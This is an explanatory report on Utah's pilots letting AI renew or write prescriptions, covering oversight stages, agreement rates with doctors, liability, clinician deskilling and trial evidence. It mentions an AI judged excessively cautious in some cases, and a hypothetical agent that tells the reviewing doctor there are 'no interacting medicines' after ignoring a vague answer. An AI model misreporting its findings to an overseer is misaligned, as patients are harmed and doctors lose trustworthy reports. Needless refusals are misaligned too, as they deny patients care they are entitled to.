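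HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that has written first-time prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels since October 2026. Doctors' involvement is meant to shrink in stages similar to those Utah has used for other companies. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has also approved a company called Legion to renew prescriptions for psychiatric medicines.

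| | Doctor reviews before issue | Doctor reviews afterwards | Later checks | Required agreement with doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month | The agreement sets no figure |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random monthly samples | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10% each month | Not reported |

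In Doctronic's first five months, the AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the other 28%, the AI recommended getting more information or a doctor's opinion. Doctors thought this caution was justified in 69% of those cases and excessive in 31%, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

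Out of 100 requests, the AI would have renewed six or seven prescriptions that a doctor would not have approved as they stood, and held back about nine that a doctor would have renewed. A rate of 91% would fail Legion's test. A disagreement is not necessarily dangerous, and Doctronic classed the cases it analysed as carrying at most "minor-to-moderate risk". But the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. If they saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, the true rate of agreement could be lower. The state has begun an independent review.

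About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. It also said that outside testers had found possible weaknesses when people deliberately tried to misuse the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the trial to be suspended immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused because a doctor was still reviewing every decision. That was a good reason to let the first stage continue, but it does not justify moving to a stage without those reviews. In October, doctors were still approving every renewal.

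A harder problem is that the AI has incomplete information about the patient. The record of dispensed medicines does not include blood tests or a diagnosis the patient forgets to mention. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) accepts that these gaps matter most for long-term illness, the trial's focus. But doctors and pharmacists also renew many prescriptions with little information. Doctors covering for colleagues work through queues of requests with limited review, and pharmacists in most states can supply an emergency refill from their own records. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, so strictly requiring full medical records could exclude the people who would gain most.

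The office therefore recommended encouraging patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and recording why any refuse. It defended this partly on the grounds that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory tests. That defence is hard to accept, because the same memo calls for laboratory results before the AI renews certain blood thinners and chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. HealthDay reports that the state has since dropped two drugs.

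### Rules for AI that acts without a clinician

Utah allows AI to prescribe by agreeing not to enforce certain licensing rules against particular companies. In return, the companies must follow an approved protocol, tell patients they are dealing with AI, and report complaints and harm. Two more companies signed such agreements in October 2026, one for prescription renewals and the other for pelvic floor exercises, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). They need written approval before reducing human oversight.

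A state cannot waive federal law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Congress has exempted some software that supports health professionals, but only if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover AI that deals directly with patients. Even so, the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in Utah, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

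The FDA has a procedure for authorising AI that works alone. In 2018, after a trial with 900 patients, it authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images. The maker had to produce evidence before selling it, whereas Utah is collecting evidence while patients use Doctronic. The EU also requires evidence first, and its medical device law generally requires an independent body to approve software that guides treatment. The AI Act's additional duties for such products begin in August 2028.

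### A wrong renewal and four parties

Suppose the cleaner takes apixaban, which prevents blood clots but makes bleeding more likely. Her hospital uses an AI agent to renew prescriptions. The agent asks what other medicines she takes, and she writes, "Just something for my back." She means over-the-counter ibuprofen, which adds to the risk of bleeding. The agent does not ask what the medicine is, and tells the reviewing doctor that there are "no interacting medicines". The doctor approves the renewal, and three weeks later the cleaner is in hospital with a bleeding stomach.

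| Party | What a court or other forum would ask | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Did she review the case as a competent doctor would? | The cleaner's answer was on her screen |
| Hospital | Did it choose, test and staff the system with reasonable care? | It gave doctors twenty seconds for each renewal |
| Manufacturer | Was the agent defective, or were the warnings inadequate? | The agent had ignored vague answers in earlier tests |
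| State regulator | Did it allow the system with adequate safeguards? | It knew of the bleeding risk and required no questions about painkillers |

The doctor has a professional duty to use her own judgement, and she cannot pass that duty to software. Following or overriding the AI's advice is negligent only if doing so falls below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor. If the doctor saw "something for my back" and did not ask what it was, the cleaner has a good case against her, because a phone call would probably have led to advice to stop the ibuprofen. If she saw only the summary and had no reason to doubt it, the case is much weaker.

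Doctors may find it safer to agree with the AI. In an experiment published in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked people to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI, compared with about 73% when an AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed with it. A doctor who expects this reaction has a reason to accept an AI warning she believes is false, which could lead to unnecessary tests.

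The hospital has to pay for its employees' negligence, and it also has duties of its own, such as using safe equipment and having enough competent staff. These duties matter most if the doctor did nothing wrong. If the hospital gives her twenty seconds for each renewal, it cannot easily defend itself by pointing out that she approved it.

The manufacturer may be liable for a defective product or a failure to warn, though American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. Makers of prescription drugs and devices can often meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor instead. That defence makes little sense when the AI renews prescriptions without a doctor. In Europe, the new product liability rules would help the cleaner more in this case than when she lost her benefit, because they cover physical injury.

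The regulator is the least likely to pay. In Utah, Doctronic has agreed to protect the state offices involved from claims arising from the trial, and governments often have immunity for licensing decisions. The regulator should still have to explain to the legislature why it allowed renewals of a blood thinner without questions about painkillers. Utah's office proposed such questions in its May memo, several months after the trial began.

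Doctronic both makes the AI and provides the service, so it cannot blame a separate hospital or supplier. Utah's agreement leaves patients' legal remedies intact, and Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance covering its AI. Yet the company's terms of service said it could not be held liable for malpractice, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The insurance would be of little use to the cleaner if the terms prevented her from claiming on it. The state office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

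The agreement also protects a doctor whose name appears on a renewal but who had no contact with the patient. The state will not discipline her for relying on the AI, although the patient could still sue. This spares her from becoming a moral crumple zone, but it also means her name on the prescription may not show that any doctor considered the case.

### What happened to endoscopists' unaided skills

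Doctors who review AI output need to keep the skills that let them notice its mistakes. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* suggests that routine use of AI may weaken these skills. The researchers followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland that began using AI to detect polyps during colonoscopies in late 2021.

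The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. They compared the three months before the centres introduced the AI with the three months after. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the endoscopist used it.

| Period | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
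| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. For every 1,000 colonoscopies, doctors would find an adenoma in about 60 fewer patients. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This does not prove that the AI caused the fall, because the researchers could not randomly assign which endoscopists had previously worked with AI. The centres also performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first, so the endoscopists may have been more rushed. Randomised trials have generally found that AI helps endoscopists detect more adenomas, but the third row shows that the rate with AI was also lower than the old rate without it. Something else may therefore have changed, such as the mix of patients. Three months is also a short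 time to lose a skill after thousands of procedures, though endoscopists could have stopped searching as carefully without losing the ability.

Even so, a hospital should not assume that its reviewers will stay as good as they were when it tested them. The pilots of Air France flight 447 had a similar problem when the autopilot disconnected. In Utah, doctors later check 5–10% of renewals, and some of these doctors may eventually be people who have rarely handled a renewal themselves. A hospital could have its clinicians decide some cases each month before they see the AI's advice, and compare the results with their earlier performance. This would take time, but without it the hospital may not discover that their skills have declined until the AI fails.

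### Evidence that AI improves care

The best recent evidence of benefit comes from breast cancer screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read each of the mammograms with the highest scores, and one radiologist read each of the others.

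Results published in 2025 showed that radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Finding more cancers is not always good, since some would never have caused harm. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, therefore covered cancers diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's screening. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and did not increase the rate of false alarms.

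These are strong results for one AI system in one country with experienced radiologists, although the trial did not measure deaths. They support the kind of oversight used in the trial, where a radiologist looked at every mammogram and the AI helped decide which ones needed a second reader. This differs from having a person approve an AI agent's finished decisions. The trial did not test whether radiologists would read as well without AI after years of working this way.

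A 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, tested an AI tool in a setting with fewer specialists. It covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the tool check their notes and warn them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. However, OpenAI was helping to study a tool built on its own model, and patients did not report significantly better recoveries. Still, the tool left decisions with the clinicians and seems to have improved those decisions.

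Utah's case for AI renewals depends more on access. The state office cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year in connection with not taking their medicines as prescribed. If the AI helps even a small share of such patients stay on treatment, it could prevent more harm than its errors cause. Utah can't establish this from doctors' agreement with the AI's recommendations. It would need to compare Doctronic's patients with similar people who renew in the usual way, and count both the harmful renewals and the people who run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment.
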